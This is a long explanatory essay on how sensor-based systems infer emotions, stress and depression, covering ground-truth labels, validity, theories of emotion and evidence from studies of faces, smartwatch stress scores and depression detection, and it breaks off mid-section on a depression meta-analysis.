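# Reading emotional and psychological states with sensors, and when a person may overrule the result

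## The states, the sensors and the people involved

Emotion recognition technology usually refers to systems that infer what a person feels from bodily signals, such as facial movement, voice, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and, more recently, brain activity. Prégent's (2026) philosophical thesis on the subject, *Emotional privacy*, uses roughly this definition. Related systems use many of the same sensors to look for stress, pain, mental disorders, lies, or awareness in patients who cannot respond. All of these systems try to identify an inner state, meaning a fact about a person that nobody else can observe directly. Clinicians, interviewers, managers and courts have so far made these judgements themselves. Using a machine to help them raises the questions of whether its output is good enough to replace human judgement, and when a person who receives that output as advice may decide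 against it.

### A wristband, a patient and a nurse

In this invented case, a clinic lends a patient a wristband that records her pulse, movement and sleep for two weeks. At her next visit, the nurse sees "probable depressive state" in the clinic's software, beside a score of 0.74 out of 1. The patient says she is fine. Under the clinic's rules the output is only advice, and the nurse has to decide whether to refer the patient to a psychiatrist.

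The patient is the subject, the person whose inner state is in question. The wristband and its software are the system, and the reading is what appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse is the reviewer, the person who receives the reading and has the formal power to decide. Conflicts can arise between any two of the subject, the system and the reviewer.

People who work with sensors know that a system's reading can conflict with the subject's own account. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) points to systematic gaps between the exercise people report and the exercise an accelerometer records, and between how well people think they slept and what a sleep tracker shows. Either the person or the system can be wrong. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools* (2025) notes that stigma and worries about privacy lead some patients to misreport, deliberately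 or not. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) points out that a change in sleep, activity or heart rhythm may come from stress, outside demands or a deliberate change of habits, and that sensor data alone do not show which. A patient whose sleep has changed may be hiding something, or she may have started a job with night shifts.

Our nurse sees both the reading and the denial, but in newer designs a large language model receives the sensor data and the person's report together and produces one answer. *Authority Inversion* found that the format of the input biases which of the two prevails. The designer cannot see this bias without examining the model's internals, and a later reviewer might never learn that the two disagreed.

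A reviewer may disagree with the system, as when a nurse who has known a patient for years thinks the reading is wrong. The mental-health clinicians interviewed for *Designing Technologies for Value-based Mental Healthcare* (2025) were interested in passive data, which a device collects without effort from the patient, because it could save work. They would not accept such data at face value as a measure of how a patient was doing, and one preferred self-report scales as long as passive data lacked rigorous validation.

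The conflict between reviewer and subject is the oldest of the three and can arise without a sensor, as when a nurse hears "fine" and doesn't believe it. But a sensor can change the outcome. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls an evening when Jodie, a young autistic woman, paced after her talk was delayed by half an hour. A friend told her that pacing wasn't helping and that she should stop. She said she thought it was helping, but he did not change his mind. Her wristband had meanwhile recorded her skin conductance, which fell while she paced and rose after she stopped and began making repetitive movements instead. When the friend saw the graph, he promised not to tell her to stop again. Picard concludes that objective information about emotion carries much more power than what people report about themselves. The story is good evidence about persuasion, since the friend accepted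 the graph after refusing to accept Jodie's own account, but one evening's recording from one person is weak evidence about pacing.

In the wristband case, the reading and the patient give different answers to the yes-or-no question of whether the patient is depressed, so a nurse who forms a definite view, however carefully, will contradict one of them. He can still decide about the referral separately. He might refer a patient he believes is well because he thinks a missed depression does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

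### What the systems claim to read

It is also possible that nobody in the clinic is wrong, because "fine" may describe how the patient feels this morning, while "depressive state" refers to the past two weeks or more. The states that such systems are said to read are of quite different kinds.

An emotion is brief and is about something, such as fear of a dog or anger at a remark. A mood is weaker, lasts for hours or days, and need not be about anything. Stress is a response to a demand, whether welcome, like a wedding, or unwelcome, like a lawsuit. Pain is an unpleasant experience that a person usually feels in a particular part of the body. A disorder such as depression is a diagnosis rather than a feeling. Clinicians make the diagnosis when a cluster of symptoms has lasted long enough (two weeks, for major depression) and causes real distress or interferes with the person's life. In the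 medical setting, awareness concerns whether someone with a severe brain injury experiences anything. Deception is a mismatch between what a person says and what they believe, and it can occur with any emotion or none.

Success in reading one of these states is weak evidence of success with another, mainly because sensors detect them through the same few bodily signals. Skin conductance rises with both fear and delight. *Beyond EDA*, a 2026 review of stress detection, gives the example of someone getting off the couch, which can raise both skin conductance and heart rate. Even a device that measured bodily arousal perfectly would not detect lies, since honest people grow nervous under questioning and some liars stay calm. In an experiment described in *Mental Stress Detection Using Physiological Sensors and Artificial Intelligence*, a skin-conductance sensor distinguished calm students from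 stressed ones during simulated exams, but this is not evidence that it could identify which of them had been depressed for months.

Even a system that measures only one state may not track how that state changes over time. In *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026) built a real counterpart to the invented wristband, using two weeks of Garmin data per person from 282 outpatients and students. They state that their model compares people with one another and was not designed to follow change within one person, so a clinic could not cite it as evidence that a band will detect when a patient gets worse. They also warn that the students' data may partly reflect academic stress, in which case a reading labelled as depression would partly measure a different state.

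Showing an emotion is also different from having one. Healey and Picard (1998), in *Digital Processing of Affective Signals*, trained an early system on a user who expressed each emotion on purpose. Many later face-reading systems learned from photographs of people who, as Prégent recounts, were told to pretend. A system may do well on such material and still recognize unposed feelings poorly.

### From signal to score

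Rosalind Picard, the engineer in the story about Jodie, started this line of research at MIT. In her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, she described the new field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions", and a book of the same title followed in 1997. She acknowledged in the report that nobody measures an emotional state directly, which sales material tends to leave out. A sensor picks up something observable that tends to accompany the state, and software infers the state from it.

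Sensors always measure something physical. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) explains the devices people wear on the wrist. *Stress in action wearables database* (Schoenmakers, Saygin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a signal, which is the continuous recording, from a parameter, such as heart rate, which software derives from the signal over a period of time. The table applies that distinction to the six most common sensors.

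| Sensor | What it physically measures | What software derives from it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light reflected from face and body | Distances between points on the face, gaze, posture | Lighting, head angle, a polite smile |
| Microphone | Changes in air pressure | Pitch, loudness, speech rate, pauses | Background noise, a cold |
| Optical pulse sensor | Light returning from the skin, which varies with the blood volume beneath | Heart rate and its variability | Exercise, a loose strap |
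| Skin-conductance sensor | How easily current passes between two electrodes, which depends on sweat | Average level, number of brief rises | Heat, movement |
| Accelerometer | Acceleration along three axes | Steps, body position, sleep times | A bus ride, taking the band off |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages on the scalp from the brain's electrical activity | Strength of rhythms at different frequencies | Blinking, a clenched jaw |

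The table lists no emotions because emotional and psychological states have to be inferred from what the sensors measure. *Depression Recognition Using Daily Wearable-Derived Physiological Data* (Shui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this inference in enough detail to follow each step.

Fifty-eight patients of a Beijing psychiatric hospital wore a wristband from nine in the morning to three in the afternoon. It sampled the pulse wave and acceleration 20 times a second and skin conductance 40 times a second. For comparison, the researchers used data on 58 healthy people from a dataset that other work had produced with the same device. Of 696 hours of recording, 488 were usable.

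Then came features, the handful of numbers that stand in for hours of recording. Software turned the pulse wave into one heart-rate value per second, and the team brought the other two signals down to the same pace. For each signal they calculated the mean, the variance and two measures of the shape of the distribution. They also wanted to capture how a signal moves over time, and for that they fitted the equation

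X_t = a₁X_{t−1} + a₂X_{t−2} + a₃X_{t−3} + ε_t

where X_t is the value in the present second, the three earlier X's are the values in the three seconds before it, and ε_t is whatever the equation fails to predict. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ summarise how far each second follows from the last few, and they became features as well. A person's working day had now shrunk to some twenty numbers.

The model is the rule that turns those numbers into an answer. In older systems, people wrote the rule by hand; Prégent gives the example of classing someone as surprised if their heart rate is above 120, their eyes are wide and their mouth is open. Shui and colleagues used an algorithm to find the rule from examples. Their best-performing method, a random forest, builds 100 decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of cut-offs on the features, and combines the trees' answers by majority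 vote. A deep neural network also finds its own features in the raw data, but it is hard to tell which ones it uses.

In Hehlmann and colleagues' data, participants above the depression cut-off walked about as many steps a day on average as those below it (6,359 against 6,314). Their average resting heart rate was higher, at 69 beats a minute against 64, but people within each group varied by more than that difference. A nurse could therefore conclude nothing about depression from one patient's heart rate of 69. The model is used to combine many signals that are each this weak.

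The algorithm learns from labelled examples, and the two studies labelled theirs differently. Shui and colleagues used psychiatrists' diagnoses. Hehlmann and colleagues used a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on which people rate their own symptoms. Apart from whether the labels are correct, the choice between them changes what the nurse's reading means. If his clinic's software learned from the PHQ-9, it predicts how the patient would fill in the questionnaire, and he could just hand her the questionnaire.

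The last step is the score. In a random forest, the natural score is the share of trees that voted one way, so 0.74 would mean that 74 out of 100 trees chose "depressed". Whether it also means a 74 per cent chance that she is depressed depends on things outside the forest, including how common depression is among the people who wear the band. Other products show several scores at once and update them as the person moves about. In Prégent's illustration, a person is scored as 80 per cent afraid, 10 per cent surprised, 5 per cent sad and 5 per cent angry. All these scores depend on many choices, which are easy to forget because the decimals look like measurement.

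A reviewer usually cannot inspect those choices in consumer devices. Jamieson and colleagues point out that most of what a smartwatch displays comes from proprietary algorithms that the public cannot examine. Their comparison of brands shows that "stress" scores can be based on different measurements. Fitbit's score uses skin conductance, heart-rate variability and sleep, while Withings uses heart-rate variability alone. One device could therefore rate a person as stressed while the other rates the same person as calm, even if both are working correctly.

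### Where the systems are in use

The most striking recent examples come from workplaces, and The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* (May 2026) lists several. MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, and Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot that rates how friendly its employees sound. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing rate and "nervousness", though a chair can't measure nervousness directly as it can a heartbeat. Other firms sell emotional analysis for hiring. According to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, many such products take their categories from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions are common to all people. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026)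 objects that good office work comes from concentration, and people who are concentrating seldom grin. European Union law already bans most workplace uses of this technology.

Nobody seems to know how big the business is. The Decoder reports an estimate of nine billion dollars a year worldwide by 2030, while Prégent cites an estimate of more than 130 billion dollars for the same year. The gap suggests that the forecasters are counting different products, and neither number deserves much weight.

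Cars have been part of the field almost from the start. They were half the subject of Healey's MIT doctoral thesis, *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology* (2000). Among present uses, Prégent mentions systems that can stop a person from driving if they appear too tired, stressed or drowsy. Detecting drowsiness is a less ambitious aim than detecting emotion, but the driver's position is harsher than in the clinic. If the car acts on the reading by itself, no one reviews the result or hears the driver's objection.

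Much of the research in health care is on depression. *Sensor‐Equipped Digital Technologies for Monitoring and Detecting Depressive Disorders*, a systematic review from March 2026, found that wrist-worn devices were the most common wearables in the studies it covered. Researchers used them to estimate whether a person has depression, how severe it is, and whether treatment is working. Brain signals can now also be recorded outside the laboratory. *Integration of Multi-Modal Biosensing Approaches for Depression*, a 2025 review, describes consumer headbands that record EEG from as few as four electrodes.

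Much of this is still research, not routine care. Hehlmann and colleagues call their results promising but "not yet fully actionable", and want future studies to test workflows in which sensor data support clinical judgement without replacing it. They are cautious because their study mostly compared outpatients with diagnosed depression to largely healthy students, and included few people in between. They expect the model to be less precise for mild or emerging symptoms. The woman in the clinic, who says she is fine and may be only a little unwell, resembles the people least represented in the study.

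## What makes a reading of an inner state correct

To check whether the wristband was right about the patient, someone has to compare its reading, "probable depressive state", with a reference standard. Machine-learning papers usually call this standard ground truth, but the term overstates its certainty, because nobody can compare a reading directly with the depression itself.

Developers use the reference standard both to label the training examples and to count the finished model's mistakes. Suppose a man is miserable but smiles through a colleague's leaving party, and five people all label his photograph "happy". A system trained on labels like theirs also classifies it as "happy", and its developers count that as correct. The reading is false, and testing on more photographs with the same kind of label won't reveal the error.

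### Five reference standards

*Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) notes that researchers often treat people's reports of their own feelings as ground truth. These reports draw on the experience itself, so they can capture feelings that don't show on the face. But even honest reports can be wrong. *Can we say a cat is a cat?* (2024), a paper on labelling bodily signals, gives the example of a person in a sad mood who perceives a happy situation as sad. That person may not be mistaken, though, since the situation may really have saddened them.

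Asking people how they feel can affect their answers. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points to earlier findings that labelling an emotion may change it and that participants tire of the task. For example, a person whose phone repeatedly asks how irritated he is may become irritated by the questions.

The timing of a self-report matters too. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two collections of recorded speech that both speakers and outside observers had rated. In one collection, speakers rated themselves right after a monologue, and their ratings of how calm or excited they were showed no agreement with the observers' ratings. In the other, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which partly made them observers too, and agreement reached 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. El-Tawil and colleagues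 think the timing probably explains the difference, although the second collection also consisted of acted conversations.

A symptom questionnaire is a more standardized kind of self-report. Everyone answers the same questions about a fixed period, so the result reflects more than their mood that morning, but the total can mislead. Each of the nine answers on the PHQ-9 is scored from 0 to 3. The father of a newborn might score 3 for poor sleep, 3 for tiredness, 3 for a changed appetite and 1 for trouble concentrating. His total would be 10, the cut-off Hehlmann and colleagues used for depression, even though he reported neither feeling down nor losing interest in things.

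A psychiatrist would not diagnose major depression without at least one of those two symptoms, and would ask about the baby. So a clinical diagnosis includes a judgement about what explains the symptoms, which a total score cannot. But the psychiatrist learns about most of the symptoms from the patient. A patient who hides low mood on a form can also hide it in an interview, and a system trained on the diagnoses will then treat her as a healthy example.

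Many developers don't ask the subject how they feel. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey of collections that rate how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, counted 13 that rely on outside observers and 6 that combine observers with self-report. Agreement among observers measures how an expression looks to other people, which is the right measure for a product that coaches public speakers but not for the man at the leaving party.

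Psychologists have for decades confused how people look with what they feel, according to Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*. Many studies of how well people "recognise" emotion used posed photographs, like those that many face-reading systems learned from. For a disgusted face, for example, the photographer told people to wrinkle their nose, part their lips and pull the lower lip down, without mentioning disgust. A viewer who answers "disgust" agrees with other viewers but is not right about a feeling, because the person photographed felt no disgust. Newer work has the same problem. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) relabelled a large set of face images with mixtures of emotions, conceded that no ground truth existed, and checked the new labels by asking people what they perceived in the faces.

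El-Tawil and colleagues measured how much the choice of standard matters. They trained speech models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and then tested them on the monologues. In rating how calm or excited speakers were, the best audio model had an agreement of 0.48 with outside observers but only 0.03, practically none, with the speakers' own ratings. The comparison is a little rough because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues, but averaging the model's output over each monologue did not improve its agreement with the speakers.

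Most models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings of pleasant versus unpleasant feeling, but one language model scored 0.8 when the topic mattered a great deal to the speaker. That would be an important exception if the result is reliable. But the researchers used the same model to classify which topics mattered, and they checked only a tenth of those classifications by hand.

Another option is to label the situation. Researchers show a frightening film, record the viewers' pulse and mark the recording "fear". This captures the emotion the researchers meant to provoke, with exact timing and without having to question the viewers. But a comedy feels different to someone who has just had bad news, as Örebro University's *Does AI help us understand human emotions?* (2026) points out, and that person's recording is still labelled "amusement".

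Buyers should be suspicious of situation labels because they can be easier to predict than people's own reports. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) describes a comparison by Yang and colleagues of labels taken from the task, from observers and from the participants themselves. The participants' own labels were the hardest to predict. A developer who wants a high accuracy figure therefore has a reason to use task or observer labels instead, and a buyer can't tell from the figure alone which labels were used.

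The remaining option is to check a reading against later events. In an article published by EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, Picard says she hopes bodily signals will reveal the changes that come before a depression, a migraine or a seizure. A company she co-founded already sells a wristband that alerts carers to convulsive seizures. Carers can check the alarm by looking for a convulsion, without asking anyone how they feel.

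Depression has no equally clear event to check a warning against. Also, if the band warns of an episode and the nurse refers the patient for treatment that prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

Some newer datasets include several standards for a correct reading. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) contains separate ratings from the speaker, the conversation partner and outside observers. A developer who uses such data must at least say whose ratings the system predicts.

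### Reliability, validity and generalisation

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when the thing it measures has not changed, or when different people apply it. It has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after and not something that merely occurs alongside it. It generalises if it still works for people, places and devices other than those its developers tested.

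A step counter can be very reliable. If a company sold the daily total as a "depression score", the score would be just as reliable but nearly useless for measuring depression, because people above and below the depression cut-off in Hehlmann and colleagues' data walked almost equally far.

Judges can also agree with one another, which is a kind of reliability, and still match a person's own labels poorly. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social-media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Five language models and a group of human strangers then labelled the same posts. The models generally agreed with one another more than the strangers did. They also matched the writers' labels better than the strangers did, but still poorly, with an average score of 0.40 out of 1. Even the writers' labels are not quite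 a record of what they felt, because Li and colleagues asked them which emotions their posts expressed.

A model can fail to generalise even when its reference standard is good. El-Tawil and colleagues further trained their audio model on speakers' own ratings from the acted conversations, which should have brought it closer to what speakers feel. On the unacted monologues, however, its agreement with speakers about pleasantness fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Singh and colleagues report a similar problem with wearables, where models trained in laboratories often perform poorly in everyday life.

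### What there is to detect

Whether a person who reports feeling sad on a happy occasion is mistaken depends on what an emotion is. If sadness has its own bodily mark, a sensor could in principle detect that the mark is missing. Psychologists disagree about whether such marks exist, and their theories imply different sensor readings.

Ekman's theory of basic emotions holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own brain mechanism, which produces a characteristic pattern. In anger, the face would show furrowed brows, wide eyes and tight lips. Newer versions allow the pattern to vary around a typical case. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) compare the supposed core pattern to a fingerprint, because it would identify the emotion wherever it appeared. The theory therefore predicts that the pattern for anger will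 be common during anger and rare at other times.

The theory would be less plausible if most angry people lacked the signature, or if people who were merely concentrating showed it about as often. Barrett and colleagues conclude that this is what the evidence on faces shows. Defenders can answer that people follow display rules, the social norms that make an employee smile at a boss he is furious with. That is certainly true of some smiles. But defenders could explain away any missing scowl this way, so for a test to be fair, researchers have to decide beforehand when people have a reason to hide what they feel.

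Appraisal theory, associated with Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer, starts from how a person evaluates an event. The same redundancy letter may upset someone with a mortgage but please someone who was about to resign. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a version of the theory in which single evaluations directly produce single elements of an expression. For example, raised eyebrows might go with finding something unexpected, whether it is good or bad. If this version is correct, a sensor should detect signs of evaluations, and a well-designed system would report "unexpected and unwelcome" before it reported "fear".

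It would count against the theory if people who evaluated an event in the same way had no facial or bodily element in common. The theory also allows the same emotion to arise in different ways, so anger can have several facial expressions. According to *Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019), the supplement to Barrett and colleagues' review, published experiments have largely not explored this variation.

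Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that emotions have no unique physical signature. On her account, the brain makes an emotion by interpreting sensations using past experience, learned concepts and the situation. A racing heart may be part of fear at the dentist's and of excitement at the start of a race. Fear also takes more than one form. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* notes that a fear of heights has different features from a fear of spiders. The theory predicts large variation within each emotion and a lot of overlap between emotions. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* concludes that the failure to find a signature is not due to the instruments.

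A bodily pattern that identified anger and little else, across people, situations and cultures, would be strong evidence against Barrett's view. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* suggests that sensitive cameras might detect facial patterns that people cannot see, so such a pattern may still be found. Finding some variation gives her view little support, because her rivals expect some too. The dispute is partly about how much variation there is, and "a lot" is too vague to settle it.

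This dispute matters to buyers of these systems because the choice of reference standard depends on it. If Ekman is right, a person can be angry and sincerely deny it while their face or pulse shows the anger. If Barrett is right, it is much harder to say what a sensor would have detected that the person missed. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that her view gives priority to self-report, so bias in self-reports matters even more.

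The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute among philosophers over whether words such as "anger" pick out natural kinds, meaning groupings that exist whatever people call them. None of this settles how to check a reading of depression, which is a diagnosis, not an emotion.

### Can a system correct the reports it learned from?

Suppose the clinic's software learned from patients' own reports, and it now contradicts a patient's report. One argument says that the nurse should never take the software's side:

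1. The developers trained the system on self-reports and tested it against self-reports.
2. In such a test, every disagreement between a reading and a report counts as the system's error.
3. To show that a report is wrong, someone needs a case in which the reading is right and the report is not.
4. The test cannot supply such a case, because it has already counted every disagreement against the system.
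5. Nothing except self-report bears on what the person felt.

The argument's conclusion is that a system trained on self-reports cannot show that self-reports are wrong. Its steps about the test are sound. A vendor who reports 90 per cent agreement with questionnaires cannot say on that basis that the patients were mistaken in the other 10 per cent. But the argument also depends on the claim that no other evidence bears on whether a self-report is wrong. That claim is open to challenge, because a system trained on self-reports may later be tested against something else.

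One reply needs no outside evidence at all. People report carelessly, and a model that has learned from thousands of reports may average the carelessness out. Write a report as

R = T + e

where T is the person's true state on some scale and e is a random error. If the errors average zero among people with the same signals, a model fitted to R will, with enough data, learn the average of T for those signals. Its answer may then lie closer to T than a single report does.

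The reply can be tested, because a model that is more accurate than a person's reports should match her next report better than her last report does. Suppose the reports' errors have a variance (the average squared error) of 4, the model's errors have a variance of 1, and all the errors are independent. The difference between two reports made within the same hour then has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, while the difference between the model's reading and a report has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. In practice, people remember what they said an hour ago and repeat it, so their errors are not independent, which makes the test harder to run.

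Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If depressed patients understate their low mood by two points because of stigma, then R = T − 2 + e, and the model learns to understate it by two points as well. No one could detect this from the reports alone. If the errors are random, the nurse could get the same benefit by asking more than once, since the average of four independent reports also has an error variance of 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

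Averaging over people also hides differences between individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used reactions to 2,185 videos and found that expressions predicted the average experience of each video very well, but individuals varied a great deal. Part of that variation reflected real differences in what people felt. The average may be enough for a film studio, but a nurse needs to know what a particular patient feels.

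The more ambitious reply compares these systems with the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings rose when things felt hotter, but later used them to correct their sense of warmth. Perhaps wristbands that were first checked against what people say they feel could likewise be used to correct what people say.

People already had reason to doubt their sense of temperature before they had thermometers. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. Thermometers were more consistent. Melting ice brought the liquid back to the same mark day after day, and instruments filled with different liquids gave roughly the same readings. People therefore had evidence about temperature that did not depend on how warm or cold something felt. According to the circularity argument, there is no such independent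 evidence for feelings.

Later events could supply some of that evidence. Researchers could record patients' reports and the band's readings on the same day, follow the patients for a year, and look at the cases where the two disagreed. If the readings predicted relapses better than the reports did in those cases, the developers would have evidence they could not get by showing that the band agrees with questionnaires. Clinicians' diagnoses could add to this evidence, but less than they seem to, because they are based largely on what the same patients say.

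The comparison is limited, because people could use a thermometer to correct their judgment of the water's temperature but not their sense of feeling cold. A person who shivers in a room at 22 degrees is not mistaken about feeling cold. A passing feeling is more like this, while depression is somewhat like the temperature of the water. Depression lasts for weeks and affects sleep, work and the risk of later episodes, so several kinds of evidence bear on it.

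## What sensors have been shown to detect

Many of the best accuracy figures for these systems come from easy tests, in which people pose an expression or researchers compare diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers. Accuracy usually falls when a test is closer to the nurse's situation, where one person behaves as usual and may be only slightly unwell. How far it falls depends on the state the system is meant to detect.

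### Faces

In 2019, Barrett and colleagues questioned whether a scowl is a reliable sign of anger. A later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Durán and Fernández-Dols supports their doubts. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that the meta-analysis found that more than 75 per cent of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not fit the textbook pattern.

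The same review reports that human observers typically classify between 15 and 65 per cent of spontaneous expressions correctly, while software classifies between 50 and 70 per cent correctly. The two ranges come from different studies, so they don't show whether software is better or worse than people at the task. Many of the "correct" answers are also situation labels, since researchers often provoke these expressions with pictures, films or smells.

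Even professional actors express emotion in many different ways. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately consistent and distinctive. Volunteers also judged the faces differently when they could read the scenario. A camera pointed at a call-centre agent records the agent's face but not the situation the agent is responding to.

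The best evidence for the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. According to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021), the team used neural networks to analyse the situations in which people made 16 facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries. Each expression went with its own set of situations, and these links were 70 per cent the same across 12 regions of the world. That would be hard to explain if facial movements were arbitrary or purely a matter of local custom.

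But the study links faces to situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A bride's father may smile at the wedding while worrying about the bill. ZME Science adds that the network first learned its 16 categories from English-speaking people in India, so the study applied one group's labels to faces everywhere. A link that holds over millions of videos can also be a poor guide to one person. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, in which viewers did report what they felt, distinguished at least 21 kinds of experience but has the same limitation.

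Results for commercial software are mixed. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a validation in which the program AFFDEX judged how positive or negative an expression was with 73 per cent accuracy on photographs of textbook expressions and 55 per cent on videos of moving faces. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) compared another program, FaceReader, with people's own ratings of their feelings. The correlation for how pleasant the feeling was came to 0.46 in one group of participants and 0.87 in another, where 1 would mean that the program and the people ranked everything in the same order. In the second group, the correlation was also 0.87 for happiness, but 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. The study found no significant correlation in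 either group for arousal, meaning how calm or excited people felt.

Those estimates are imprecise; the 0.46, for example, had a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.69. In a larger study, *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 148 Korean adults films meant to cause joy, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion, and reported that the participants' analysed expressions diverged from their own accounts. So there is some evidence for programs that rate a face as cheerful, but much less for programs that claim to tell anxiety from concentration in someone who isn't trying to show anything.

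Software that depends on the whole face also does badly when part of it is covered. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) worked with virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows. Twenty volunteers looked at photographs of expressions, tried to feel each emotion and then copied the face. An existing program, OpenFace 3.0, got about 16 per cent right, while guessing among the seven options would get about 14 per cent.

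The team's own system combined video of the lower face with sensors that recorded muscle activity under the headset, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system catches most cases of an emotion and rarely applies the label to other cases. The team tested the system on only two people, so the score could have been very different with another pair. Even a perfect score would only have shown that the system could identify which facial expression the volunteers were copying.

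### Heartbeat, sweat and stress

A racing heart is harder to fake than a smile but no easier to interpret. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that provoked emotions in healthy adults and measured responses such as heart rate and sweating. The body often reacted, but the pattern of reactions varied a good deal within each emotion and did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Barrett, one of the researchers, is a party to the dispute about bodily signatures, and the video study came from researchers on the other side.

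Averages across many people could still hide a pattern that is stable within one person. Perhaps my heart responds to anger differently from yours, and a wristband could be trained to recognize each of our patterns. It therefore matters whether a reading tracks changes in a single wearer's state over time.

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues tested whether a smartwatch's stress score was higher when students reported more stress than was usual for them. The students were taking part in WARN-D, a Dutch project to build an early-warning system for depression. For 85 days they wore a Garmin watch and answered four short surveys a day on their phones, in which they rated "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, its variability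 and movement. For 730 students, the researchers compared the ratings with the average score over the half-hour around each survey.

The watch's stress score was barely related to the stress students reported. The standardised association between the two was 0.026, where 0 means no relation. For each extra point of reported stress, the watch's score rose by about half a point out of 100, so a student who went from the bottom of the reporting scale to the top would score about three points higher. Time of day made far more difference, with evening scores about 23 points above morning scores at the same level of reported stress. If students differ in the way the statistical model assumes, about a third of them had lower scores when they reported more stress.

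Siepe and colleagues tried 15 combinations of window length and timing, with windows of 15 minutes to four hours placed before, around or after the survey. The watch's score never rose by more than 0.67 points for each point of reported stress, so the choice of a half-hour window did not cause this result.

Careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same project found a clearer relation for sleep. When students rated their sleep one point better than usual, the watch had recorded about 20 minutes more sleep, a standardised association of 0.26. For tiredness, which the researchers compared with Garmin's "body battery" score, the association was 0.082 in the expected direction. The association was strongest for sleep, which is a fairly definite behaviour for a sensor to detect, though the students rated its quality while the watch measured its duration.

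One plausible reason for the result on stress is that a fast heartbeat can mean excitement as well as fear, as Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, says in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025). Another is that the body can be under strain without the person feeling stressed. Siepe and colleagues describe a study by Guan and others in which the same model of watch recorded raised stress for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The score arguably reflected real strain on their bodies, but would have been wrong as a statement about how they felt.

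The score itself may be partly at fault. About 57 per cent of stress values fell between 0 and 25, the band that Garmin calls a resting state, and the distribution had an odd break at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress of the bodily measures it examined, while Garmin's score added only marginal predictive value. A clinic that buys the score could be getting less information than the sensor collected.

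The surveys had weaknesses too. A single question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and the students' average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation for the watch to detect. The project also excluded people with moderate to high levels of depression. A more stressed group might show a closer match between the watch readings and survey answers, although differences in depression among the students who took part made no significant difference to the result.

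Siepe and colleagues suggest that the score may still be useful for prediction because it contains information that people's reports lack. That would need its own test, for example against later illness. Until someone has done that test, the nurse has no good reason to treat a high stress score as evidence that a patient who says she feels calm is mistaken.

### Depression

The published figures for depression look much better. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies that tried to tell depressed from healthy people. Sensitivity, the share of depressed people the systems flagged, was 0.89. Specificity, the share of healthy people they cleared, was 0.93, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.96.

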